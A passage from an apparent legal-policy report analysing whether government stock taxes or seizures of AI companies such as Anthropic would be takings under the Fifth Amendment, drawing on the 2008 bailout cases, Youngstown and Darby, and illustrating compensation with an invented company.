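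Somin has the better argument as the bill stands. The bill requires companies to hand over one particular kind of property, their stock, and does not let them pay in cash instead. It also gives the government enough votes to block or direct what the owners do with the rest.

Even so, the tax label could help the government in court. Federal law generally bars lawsuits to stop the collection of a tax, so a company might have to issue the shares first and sue afterwards. The 2008 Act similarly kept courts from stopping the net worth sweep. If a court later found the tax unconstitutional, the right to seek a refund would normally belong to the company, as the taxpayer, and not to its shareholders.

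### Stock as the price of a benefit

Somin suggested that Sanders might get around the Takings Clause by using subsidies or regulatory pressure, instead of an outright transfer, to get companies to give up control. He thought this approach was also open to legal objections but less obviously unconstitutional. The government has already done something similar. It received a "golden share," a share with special control rights, in US Steel as a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel, according to IANS (2026).

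Avi-Yonah, who is sympathetic to public ownership, would prefer that the government hold a golden share in the leading AI companies or regulate them like public utilities. Either way, the government would have power over the companies without taking half their value.

If Congress offered AI companies cheap federal land for data centers in return for stock, a company that could refuse and carry on as before would find it hard to claim a taking. If refusing would ruin the company, shareholders could argue coercion, as the Chrysler dealers did.

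The Sanders bill offers no such exchange. A company could avoid the tax only by leaving the AI business or staying below $200 million in receipts. The bill's defenders might say that doing AI business in the United States is itself the benefit. The government made that argument in *Horne*, saying growers who disliked the program could plant other crops or sell their grapes for wine. The Court replied that selling one's own produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return.

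### Old shares and new shares

The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares could not comply with the bill by transferring 50 of its existing shares. It would have to issue 100 new shares to the Treasury, for a total of 200. Suppose the company is worth $1,000, and one of its owners has 10 shares.

| | Government takes existing shares | Company issues new shares |
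|---|---|---|
| Shares the government receives | 50 | 100 |
| Total shares afterwards | 100 | 200 |
| Value of each share | $10 | $5 |
| What the owner of 10 shares has left | 5 shares worth $50 | 10 shares worth $50 |
| Who probably has the claim | Each owner | The company |
| Payment that would restore the old owners' wealth | $500 to the owners | $1,000 to the company |

The owner loses $50 either way. The payment to the company has to be twice as large because half its benefit would go to the government.

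The bill requires AI companies to issue new shares, whereas Somin's comparison with half a house fits a transfer of existing ones. Under the AIG ruling, a claim over new shares would probably belong to the company, so a shareholder who sued on their own behalf in the Court of Federal Claims could lose before the judge considered whether the transfer was a tax or a taking.

Owners would still have better arguments than Starr had. AIG's directors agreed to issue the stock and got a loan in return, so the Federal Circuit could describe the deal as an overpayment. The Sanders bill would force the company to issue stock and give it nothing in return. The bill would also cancel any right of shareholders to vote on new stock, so owners might be able to bring a separate claim over the lost vote, which Starr had waived in its own case.

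The owners could add that the transfer would leave the company itself no poorer. Its ownership would change, but it would have the same cash, models and staff. In the net worth sweep case, the Department of Justice could answer a similar argument by pointing to the money that had left Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It could not give that answer here, because no money would leave the company.

But if the owners' argument failed, the government might use the same facts against the company, arguing that it had lost nothing that required compensation. If a court accepted that and also followed the AIG ruling, the owners would lose half the value of their investment and nobody could recover it. The company could answer that the AIG ruling treated cheap new stock as a loss to the company. The government could hardly rely on that reasoning to defeat the owners and then reject it when the company sued.

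The company would also be in a better position to sue than Fannie Mae was. Its directors would still be independent when the bill passed, and they would have 90 days to prepare a claim before the tax took effect. They could file it as soon as the company issued the shares. If they waited until the commission had elected its own directors, up to half the board might oppose a suit.

If the courts found a taking, compensation would probably be close to the market value of the stock the owners lost, because a healthy AI company would not have been about to fail. Sanders's office estimates that value at about $7 trillion, and a government that had to pay it would in effect have bought the stock at full price.

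### Stakes that companies agree to give

In June 2026, President Trump discussed a different kind of stake, describing arrangements in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner" with AI companies (quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) described these stakes as voluntary. A company that freely gives the government stock has no takings claim, and shareholders who think it gave away too much would have to blame the directors.

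Cases are harder when a company agrees because it is afraid to refuse. The Cato Institute (2026) put "voluntary" in quotation marks when it discussed such deals. If officials had no legal authority to demand the stock, the company could sue to get it back, as the shipping company Suwannee did to recover its $20,000. Bearer-Friend and Polcz worry instead that companies will offer stock in return for weaker regulation, and that a later administration could cancel the deal.

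*OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on July 2 that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of its stock. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other AI companies do the same, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by July 6, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Asked again about stakes in the two companies in an interview with TIME, Trump said, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, October 1, 2026).

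Sanders's bill went to committee the day he introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warned in August that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

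## Seizing only the controlling shares of Anthropic

The Sanders bill would give the government half of an AI company's value along with half of its votes. In November 2026, Porcaro described a way to take control of Anthropic without taking its value. The holders of two special shares choose the company's directors, and neither share carries any claim on its profits. If the government seized only those two shares, he argued, it would have to pay something because control of Anthropic has value, but it might pay far less than $1.4 trillion, the valuation Anthropic then hoped for in its public offering. A war, an especially dangerous AI system or a quarrel with the administration might prompt the seizure. No court has ruled on such a seizure, and Porcaro accepted that judges might be skeptical of it.

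Anthropic has since held the offering. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the expected range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026)). By the time the offering closed on November 20, the company and some of its existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic 2026). On December 3 the shares closed at $121.04, for a market value of $1.58 trillion (MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026)). Unlike that figure, the $1.5 trillion is fully diluted (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026)), meaning that it includes shares the company may still have to issue. On that basis the December 3 price implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

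### Who controls the company

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. The trust in the first row is a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic set up the trust to help keep the company to its public mission. The numbers of directors come from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

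| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
| F (one share) | An LLC owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors | None |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9 percent | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
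| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The government would need both special shares for secure control of the board. The Class T share alone would let it elect most of the directors, but one of the trust's four seats needs a further approval. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. The Class F share alone would give the government three of the seven directors. Anthropic told investors that the holders of the two shares can together elect the whole board.

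The Class F share might not last in the government's hands. It disappears if the LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If the government seized the LLC, five founders might be able to end the share by leaving. If it seized the share itself, a court might have to decide whether the rule still applied. Without the Class F share, the Class A shareholders would decide the general vote.

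Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote, and that the trust might use its powers against their financial interests. Porcaro thought the warnings might not cover the possibility of the government taking the trust's place.

### What the two shares are worth

The trust and the founders' LLC would each have a direct claim, because the government would have taken an existing share from its owner. Starr lost because a claim over new shares issued at a low price belongs to the company, but that rule wouldn't apply here. The trust and the LLC would have difficulty proving how much they were owed, since compensation is usually market value and these shares pay nothing and have no market. The Supreme Court allows other measures when market value is too hard to find, and this looks like such a case.

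Government lawyers would rely on the rule that compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain. The trustees have no financial stake, so they would lose no money. The founders' LLC would lose votes that never paid it anything. Lichtenberg points out that the Class F share lets the founders keep their influence even if they give away 98 percent of their stock, so its value to them is mostly not financial. On this view, the government could offer a token sum, like the $500,000 it paid for 79.9 percent of the votes at AIG.

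A court would probably resist awarding almost nothing, because other people would pay for control of Anthropic. How much they would pay depends on what else they own. Suppose the small company with 100 million shares at $2 also has one controlling share with no claim on profits. An investor with 10 million ordinary shares believes that better management would raise their price to $2.20. She would gain $2 million, so she might pay up to that much for control. An investor with no ordinary shares would gain nothing from better management, and a controlling shareholder's duties would forbid him to profit by making the company deal with him on unfair terms. A competitor might pay a lot just to slow the company down, and a judge would have to decide whether to count such a buyer.

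Share prices at other companies reveal little about what investors would pay to keep the government out. Porcaro notes that Alphabet's nonvoting stock trades at a slight discount to its voting stock. But the voting shares that the public can buy don't carry control of Alphabet either, so the discount reflects only the value of a vote that rarely changes anything. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after going public, while companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Perhaps investors lose little by leaving founders in charge, or perhaps only the most attractive companies can sell stock on those terms.

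Control is easier to price when it comes with a large economic stake. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock and has 61 percent of the votes, by Porcaro's figures. Meta was worth $1.63 trillion on December 3, so a government that seized his shares would owe about $210 billion, not counting any payment for the extra votes. OpenAI is closer to Anthropic in this respect. The nonprofit that controls it owns 26 percent of the stock but can appoint every director, and a government might try to take that power without taking the stock.

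The comparison with $1.4 trillion exaggerates the discount. Investors who bought Anthropic's stock at $83 were paying for a share of its profits, knowing that other people would control it. That valuation therefore excludes the price of control, and a buyer who wanted both the profits and control would have to pay more. Even a 2 percent control premium on $1.5 trillion would be $30 billion. A judge who looked only at the trustees' finances would award close to zero, and it is hard to say which approach would win.

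The founders could seek a larger award by arguing that the seizure reduced the value of their other shares. When the government takes part of a piece of land, it normally pays for any damage to the part the owner keeps. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $29 billion at the December 3 price. If the seizure cut the price by 10 percent, the seven founders would together lose about $20 billion. The government would answer that the land rule does not apply because the LLC owned the controlling share, while the founders own the Class A shares themselves. A court might also hesitate to pay the founders for a price drop when every other shareholder suffered it without compensation.

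Any compensation for the two shares would go to the trust and the LLC, not to the public shareholders. The trust might care more about recovering its share than about money. If the seizure was unlawful, the trust could ask a federal district court to set it aside.

### Shareholders who keep their stock

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, according to Zinner, mostly or entirely in shares without general votes. If the government took the two special shares, these companies and the public would keep their stock, but it might be worth much less. If the market value fell by half from its December 3 level, they would lose about $790 billion on paper.

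They could argue that the government had in substance taken the whole company, because it would choose all the directors, who choose the executives, who decide what happens to the models and the computers. A court that cared about substance might see little difference between such control and ownership. And in *Tyler*, the case about a home sold for unpaid taxes, the Supreme Court refused to let a state avoid the Takings Clause by redefining property.

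The Federal Circuit has paid more attention to form. In the AIG case, it distinguished taking existing shares from issuing new ones, although owners could lose the same amount either way. The Court of Federal Claims told the last GM dealers that the government takes a contract directly only if it acquires the owner's rights under it. Here the government would acquire none of the ordinary shareholders' rights, and they would not lose control, because they never had it. A judge would therefore probably refuse to order payment for the entire company on the day of the seizure. The shareholders could still allege a regulatory taking, and a fall of $790 billion would be strong evidence of economic impact.

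The closest ruling is *Washington Federal*, in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders got nothing for losing control, partly because the companies were highly regulated and the 2008 Act already let the FHFA take them over. Anthropic's shareholders could argue that neither was true of their company. But the Federal Circuit also held that the takings claim belonged to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rather than to their shareholders, and that holding would be harder to overcome.

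The ordinary shareholders would have a better case once the government began to use its control. Suppose the new directors gave the armed forces most of Anthropic's computing power without charge. The government would then be using the company's property and could no longer say that it had taken only two shares. Anthropic would have a claim for the value of the computing. The claim would be derivative, but any money recovered would be worth more to the owners than at Fannie Mae or under the Sanders bill, because the Class T and Class F shares have no claim on profits, so the ordinary shareholders would get the whole benefit. As at AIG, the obstacle would be persuading the government's chosen directors to sue the government, or persuading a court to excuse shareholders from asking them.

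If the directors instead sent Anthropic's profits to the Treasury, shareholders could bring the kind of contract claim that won $812 million from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHFA. But Anthropic itself would owe the damages, because the promises in a share bind the company. Since the ordinary shareholders own all of Anthropic's value, they would mostly be paying themselves. A court order stopping the payments to the Treasury would help them more. The 2008 Act barred courts from issuing such an order against the FHFA, but no similar statute covers Anthropic.

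The government could also use its control to acquire the value still held by the other owners. Under Anthropic's charter before the offering, a simple majority of directors could issue stock the charter already authorized, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If a government-controlled board sold the Treasury billions of Class A shares for a few cents each, the other owners would suffer the same dilution as AIG's shareholders, and their claim would probably belong to the company too. Seizing control and then diluting the other owners would therefore cost the government less than buying the company's stock, unless the company managed to sue.

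### What investors in a public benefit corporation can expect

Porcaro thinks the ordinary shareholders may have a "surprisingly weak case" because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Someone who bought the stock on those terms could hardly complain if the trust's directors delayed a profitable model because they thought it was unsafe.

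How much this helps the government depends on what the government does. If its directors shelved a dangerous model, they might be doing what the trust would have done. Giving the armed forces free computing would be harder to defend, although the directors could say that national security benefits humanity in the long run. Sending all the profits to the Treasury probably wouldn't count as balancing, since it would give no weight to the stockholders' financial interests.

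The law behind the Fannie Mae takeover gave the government more discretion than this, and a jury still found that the FHFA had violated the shareholders' reasonable expectations. Anthropic's warnings also concerned a trust with a stated mission and no financial stake. An investor could accept the risks of such a trust without accepting that the government might replace it. Porcaro's article on the theory of a seizure appeared nine days before trading began, but it gave the government no new power and should count for little as a warning.

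The government would also be taking control of a company with large bills. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale of stock alongside it, so it could pay for a while. Porcaro warns that engineers might leave after a seizure. If customers followed them, Anthropic could run short of money and need a government rescue. The Chrysler case left open how a court should measure the owners' loss when the government itself caused the company's trouble.

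## How a national security takeover of an AI company would differ from 2008

Courts have now decided most of the suits over the 2008 rescues, and private plaintiffs won money in only one. The table lists only the results that still stand.

| What the government took | Authority | Who sued | Claim | Result | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.9 percent of AIG's votes, in new stock | Federal Reserve Act, section 13(3) | Starr and other shareholders | Illegal exaction and taking | Lost in 2017, because the claim belonged to AIG | $0 |
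| Chrysler dealers' franchises, through a condition on aid | Bailout law of October 2008 | Dealers | Regulatory taking | Lost in 2020, because they could not prove the franchises had value without the aid | $0 |
| Control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 2008 Act | A bank, an investor and a pension fund | Illegal exaction and taking | Lost in 2022, partly because the companies had not challenged the takeover in time | $0 |
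| The two companies' profits | 2008 Act | Shareholders | The FHFA exceeded its powers | Lost in 2021, because the Act allowed the sweep | No order against the sweep |
| The same profits | 2008 Act | Shareholders, some on the companies' behalf | Taking and illegal exaction | Lost in 2022 and again in 2025 | $0 |
| The same profits | 2008 Act | Shareholders | Breach of the implied covenant | Won in July 2026, though the Supreme Court could still take the case | $812 million |

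All of these companies had received public money or a promise of it, and the government could cite an act of Congress in each case. If a president seized a healthy AI company on national security grounds, there might be no public money, promised or paid, and no act of Congress to cite.

### A company that did not need rescuing

The comparison that defeated the Chrysler dealers, and led Wheeler to award AIG's shareholders nothing, would not hurt the owners of a healthy AI company, because its share price would include no value from a public loan for a court to subtract. This difference from 2008 helps owners the most, since it could raise an award from zero to nearly full market value. They would still face the rule that a claim over newly issued shares belongs to the company.

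A national security purpose would not by itself excuse the government from paying compensation. During the Second World War it took possession of coal mines to prevent strikes, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court held that it owed compensation to a mine's owner. In 1952 the Court held that the government did not owe compensation for oil facilities that the Army had destroyed in the Philippines as Japanese forces approached. The seizure of an AI company in San Francisco would be more like that of the coal mines, because no enemy army would be approaching.

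Closing a business can cost the government much less than running it. During the same war, the government shut down gold mines to free miners and equipment to mine copper and other metals. In 1958 the Court found no taking, because the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them. An order to switch off a dangerous AI model resembles the gold mine order, while running the model for the armed forces would be closer to the coal mine case.

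Government lawyers might use this contrast to argue for a low award. They could say that the government could lawfully have suspended the company's best model without paying, so the owners lost only what the company would have been worth with that model suspended. This would resemble the argument that AIG had no right to a loan. *Horne*, the raisin case, is a good precedent for the owners on whether the government owes anything. The Supreme Court accepted that the government could have limited raisin sales without a physical taking, but held that it still had to pay for the raisins it took, because the Constitution is concerned with "means as well as ends."

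*Horne* is a weaker answer on the amount of compensation. If the government had already suspended the model on good evidence of danger, buyers would have paid less for the shares, so compensation at market value would be lower. If it only had the power to suspend the model, the share price would already reflect whatever risk investors saw in that power, and a court would have little reason to subtract more.

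Some AI companies may not stay financially healthy. A resolution that Rep. Greg Casar submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in October states that AI-related firms hold trillions of dollars in debt, and that Congress must refuse extra funds to companies that an AI market crash pushes toward insolvency. The measure is nonbinding and calls for failing businesses to enter bankruptcy (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). If the government took over an AI company after its lenders had fled, the owners would face the same problem of proof as the Chrysler dealers. That problem would be worse if Congress had declared its opposition to bailouts, because the owners would find it harder to argue that the company would otherwise have received help on easier terms.

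### No conservator for AI companies

No federal statute appears to let an agency take over an AI company the way the FHFA took over Fannie Mae. The bills now before Congress mostly deal with AI models rather than control of the companies.

The most detailed proposal is Rep. Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on new findings. The company's directors would keep their powers over everything else.

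Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill to let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. States have gone further than Congress in passing laws, but they have not claimed more control. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

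One U.S. Senate bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, does mention nationalization. It would require developers of the largest models to give the Department of Energy, on request, their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run a copy). The department would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures." The bill would require proposals but would not create a conservator. If anything, it suggests that its sponsors thought the government would need new authority to take over a company.

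The difference in regulation favors an AI company's owners for now. The Federal Circuit's rulings against Fannie Mae's shareholders, like its earlier rulings on seized banks, depended on laws that already allowed the government to take over the company. But AI may come to be regulated more like banking. The Supreme Court has said that a company has less reason to expect freedom from new rules in an industry that has long been the focus of public concern and regulation. After a decade of inspections and emergency orders, government lawyers would make that argument about AI. Owners could reply that a power to suspend one model is very different from a power to replace the board.

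Congress could also pass a conservatorship law and use it a few weeks later, as happened in 2008. It is uncertain how far such a law could limit existing shareholders' claims. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem of timing in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data in order to sell pesticides. The Court held that Monsanto could claim a taking of data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when federal law promised to keep such data confidential. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted later, because a new law had warned companies that the agency might use or disclose their data.

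The new law did not defeat Monsanto's claim over data it had already submitted under the promise. AI shareholders would argue that a conservatorship law can't reduce what they bought before Congress passed it. But the government has made them no specific promise to leave their company alone, and Monsanto lost its claim over data submitted before 1972, when no such promise existed. The shareholders would do better to rely on *Tyler*, the tax sale case, in which the Court refused to let a state erase a traditional property right by statute.

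If the claim belongs to the company, the date each shareholder bought shares may not matter. An AI company would have owned its models, computers and cash before the new law, whoever held its shares. Its claim to profits earned afterwards would be weaker, because the government could argue that the company earned them subject to the law.

### Seizing a company without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, although no statute authorized it. The companies sued, and 55 days after the order the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. It held that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants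 in labor disputes and had decided against it.

Owners who wanted their AI company back would rely heavily on *Youngstown*. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurring opinion that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress, and is uncertain when Congress is silent. The government would reply that Congress has not rejected a power to seize AI companies, so the president would not be defying it as Truman did. The president might also look to an existing statute, such as the provision of the Selective Service Act that lets him take possession of a plant that refuses certain military orders, in return for fair compensation. Congress wrote that provision with factories in mind, and a court might well refuse to apply it to an entire AI company.

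Even a quick victory in court might not restore everything. The steel companies got their mills back after 55 days, but officials who controlled an AI company for that long could copy its models. A court could order them to delete the copies, but it would be hard to check whether they had.

If the government lacked authority to seize the company, the owners could recover it more easily but may find it harder to get compensation. In *Youngstown* the Court noted that some of its earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials had taken unlawfully, but it did not decide the question. On a strict view, officials who exceed their powers are not acting for the United States, so the United States owes nothing for what they take. The Court also thought the steel companies' losses would be difficult or impossible to measure, which was a reason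 to stop the seizure at once.

The Federal Circuit rejected the strict view in *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998), where an agency had denied a company a drilling permit, possibly because it misread a statute. The court held that the company could claim a taking even if the denial was unlawful, because interpreting such statutes was part of the officials' job and they had apparently done so in good faith.

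The Federal Circuit applied that rule to a much larger dispute in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned evictions for unpaid rent nationwide to slow the spread of COVID-19. The ban remained largely in effect for nearly a year, until the Supreme Court found that its challengers were "virtually certain" to show that the CDC had exceeded its powers. Landlords also sued for compensation. After months of defending the ban as lawful, the government argued that it owed them nothing because the ban was unauthorized.

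Judge Prost, writing for a two-to-one majority, rejected the government's theory because it would let officials occupy someone's property, resist the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay because they had no right to be there. She held that an unlawful act can still be "authorized" for a takings claim. The act must fall within the normal scope of the officials' duties, which usually means a good-faith attempt to carry out an act of Congress, and it must not violate an explicit prohibition or some other clear sign of what Congress wanted.

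In older cases, whether the government had to pay for property depended on whether the taking was authorized. In 1888 the Supreme Court held that the government would have to pay for land the secretary of war took for a dam, even if some of it lay outside the survey Congress had approved. In another case, the government did not have to pay for the period when an army general held property that only the secretary of war had the power to take. An owner also lost a takings claim over the proposed expansion of a military base because Congress had twice rejected the expansion.

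Suppose the Pentagon took control of an AI company under a defense statute, and a court later decided that the statute did not authorize the takeover. If the officials had relied in good faith on a plausible reading of the statute, the owners could still claim compensation under *Darby*. The claim would be weaker if the president relied only on his own constitutional powers, because officials would not be carrying out any act of Congress. The owners could answer that a direct presidential order is plainly an act of the government, and the court in *Darby* counted a presidential directive in the landlords' favor.

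The government might also argue that Congress had prohibited the takeover. The 1945 law that Wheeler cited in the AIG case bars agencies from acquiring a corporation to act as a government agency unless Congress specifically allows it. Government lawyers would first have to defend the seizure and then, after losing, argue that it had broken this law so clearly that the owners were not entitled to payment. *Darby* shows that they are willing to change position like this. A vote in Congress against nationalization could likewise help owners who wanted an order to return the company but hurt their claim for money.

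If the takings claim failed, the owners could try illegal exaction, which does not require the government's act to have been authorized. The trial court in *Darby* dismissed the landlords' exaction claim because they had not paid the government anything, according to Marzulla, a law firm that handles takings cases. Owners of seized shares would not have that problem, since the government would be holding their property. But they might still have to identify a statute that entitled them to money, as Judge Wallach insisted in the AIG appeal.

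Wheeler did not rule on Starr's takings claim once he had found the AIG acquisition unlawful. After *Darby*, a judge could find a takeover unlawful and still consider whether it was a taking.

The landlords' victory has survived so far. In June 2025, the full Federal Circuit voted 7–3 not to rehear the case. Judge Raymond Chen voted with the majority but called the dissent's interpretation reasonable and wrote that only the Supreme Court could clarify what "authorized" means, according to Bisnow. The U.S. Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to give the government until November 3, 2025 to seek review. The government let that date pass without filing, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), an article for a landlords' association that had helped bring the suit. The case was due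 to return to the trial court, where the landlords still had to prove a taking and the amount they had lost, because the Federal Circuit had held only that their complaint was good enough to proceed.

*Darby* is therefore binding on the Court of Federal Claims, but it may be overturned in a case about an AI company. Judge Dyk, who wrote the 2014 opinion in the car dealers' case, dissented. He thought that the government cannot be made liable by officials who exceed the statute they are acting under, and that owners should seek a court order instead. According to Poist, he warned that the eviction ban could cost the government more than $50 billion. Anthropic's market value in early December 2026 was about 30 times that. The requirement that officials have authority exists to protect Congress's control over public spending, and a claim of that size would give the Supreme Court a strong reason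 to decide whether Dyk was right.

### What investors had reason to expect

Davidson argued that the 2008 takeovers changed what investors can reasonably expect, which matters in a regulatory taking case. A developer who buys land with a height limit can hardly claim compensation for being unable to build a tower. Some limits are so basic to ownership that they apply even if no regulation states them. For example, owning land never included a right to poison the neighbors with toxic waste. Davidson thought the possibility of a government takeover might become such a limit on owning companies whose failure could damage the economy.

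Some AI companies might now belong in that group. Casar's resolution says that AI-related stocks account for as much as 75 percent of the S&P 500's returns since October 2022. But a warning that the government may impose harsh terms on a failing company does not cover seizing a successful one for making a product that is dangerous or useful in war.

The cases also gave investors less warning than Davidson expected. His argument depended on the shareholders losing, and they did lose most of the cases, but often for reasons that had little to do with investors' expectations, such as who owned the claim. The rulings on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac come closest to supporting his argument, but those companies had federal charters and a regulator with the power to take them over. And shareholders won the contract case because a jury found that the sweep had defeated their reasonable expectations.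 An investor who studied these results would learn that suing the government is difficult, but not that the government may take over any important company without paying.

Talk of nationalization is an even weaker warning, because a proposal gives the government no power over anyone's property. There has been plenty of such talk in 2026. In November, Wu (2026) wrote in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* that Washington had decided it wanted to own a piece of AI. But if talk were enough to weaken a claim, officials could reduce the compensation owed for a seizure by threatening it often.

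The government's recent conduct might also lead investors to expect officials to negotiate for a stake rather than take one by force. Klaassen described the government's stakes in 40 companies as bids for control, but it acquired them through deals. If Anthropic's own list of warnings left out a seizure, as Porcaro suggested, it is hard to say that investors should have foreseen one. Future filings may well include that warning, and government lawyers would quote it. But a company writes such warnings to protect itself from suits by investors, and they do not waive the investors' rights against the government.

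Talk of a seizure could still reduce the owners' award by lowering the share price beforehand. The Supreme Court said in 1961 that once the government is committed to a taking, courts should ignore any fall in value caused by the prospect of it. Vague threats made years earlier might not count as a commitment, so a court might use the lower price. Owners would want evidence of when officials decided to act.

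People who bought shares after a warning or a new law could rely on *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001). Palazzolo owned coastal wetlands that the state would not let him fill and build on. He had acquired the land personally after the state adopted its wetlands rules, and the state supreme court said this barred his takings claim. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that if every transfer of property ended the right to object, nobody could challenge an unreasonable rule once the earlier owners had died or sold.

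*Palazzolo* allows later buyers to sue but does not guarantee that they will win. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, wrote that the rules in force when someone acquires property still help show what that person could reasonably expect. Palazzolo himself eventually lost in the state courts. So an investor who bought AI shares the day after Congress created a conservator could sue, but would have a weaker case than someone who had owned them for years. Consistent with O'Connor's view, the D.C. Circuit remarked that investors who bought shares after one profit sweep could not call a second one unprecedented.

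*Horne* is a stronger reply when the government takes the shares themselves. Federal rules had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop since 1949, but the growers won despite those decades of warning. The Supreme Court said that people may expect new regulations but do not expect the government to take their property away. If the government seized existing shares in an AI company, it should therefore have to pay for them, however much officials had talked about nationalization beforehand. Davidson's argument matters more if the government takes control but leaves the shares with their owners, because courts would then probably treat the case as a regulatory taking and consider the owners' expectations.

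## Four takeovers of an invented AI company, with the sums

This section uses an invented AI company, Tamarack, to show how much money depends on the method of a takeover. Tamarack is a Delaware corporation with a billion shares of a single class. They trade publicly at $100 each, so the company is worth $100 billion. All figures for Tamarack are illustrative, not forecasts for any real company.

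| Takeover | Who sues | Claim | Compared with | Illustrative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government takes every share of the healthy company | Each owner | Taking | No seizure | $100 billion |
| Government lends to the failing company in return for 79.9 percent | Probably the company | Taking or illegal exaction | Bankruptcy, or a private rescue | $0, or $7.94 billion |
| Agency takes control under a new law and later sweeps the profits | Each owner | Breach of contract | The share price just before the sweep | $12 billion |
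| Government blacklists the company and then takes every share | Each owner | Taking | The value after the blacklisting, or before it | $40 billion, or $100 billion |

### Taking every share of a healthy company

If the government orders Tamarack's owners to hand over their shares, each owner can sue for a taking in the Court of Federal Claims. The shares would be worth $100 each without the seizure, so an owner of 1,000 shares has lost $100,000, and the owners together have lost $100 billion.

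Courts exclude any special value that property has to the government, as the U.S. Supreme Court said in 1943, so the owners would get $100 billion even if Tamarack's best model were worth $300 billion to the Pentagon. Courts do consider what other buyers would pay. If a large software company had made a firm offer of $120 a share the week before the takeover, the owners could argue that the whole company was worth $120 billion.

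The owners might have to wait for their money. A 1931 law lets the government take land at once if it deposits its estimate of the price with a court, and the landowners can draw on the deposit while they argue for more. (They may have to give some back. In the 1943 case, a jury valued three owners' land at less than the $850 each had received.) That law is about land, so the owners of seized shares might receive nothing until they won. Compensation normally includes interest for the delay. At 4 percent simple interest, five years would add $20 billion to Tamarack's $100 billion.

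### A loan in return for 79.9 percent

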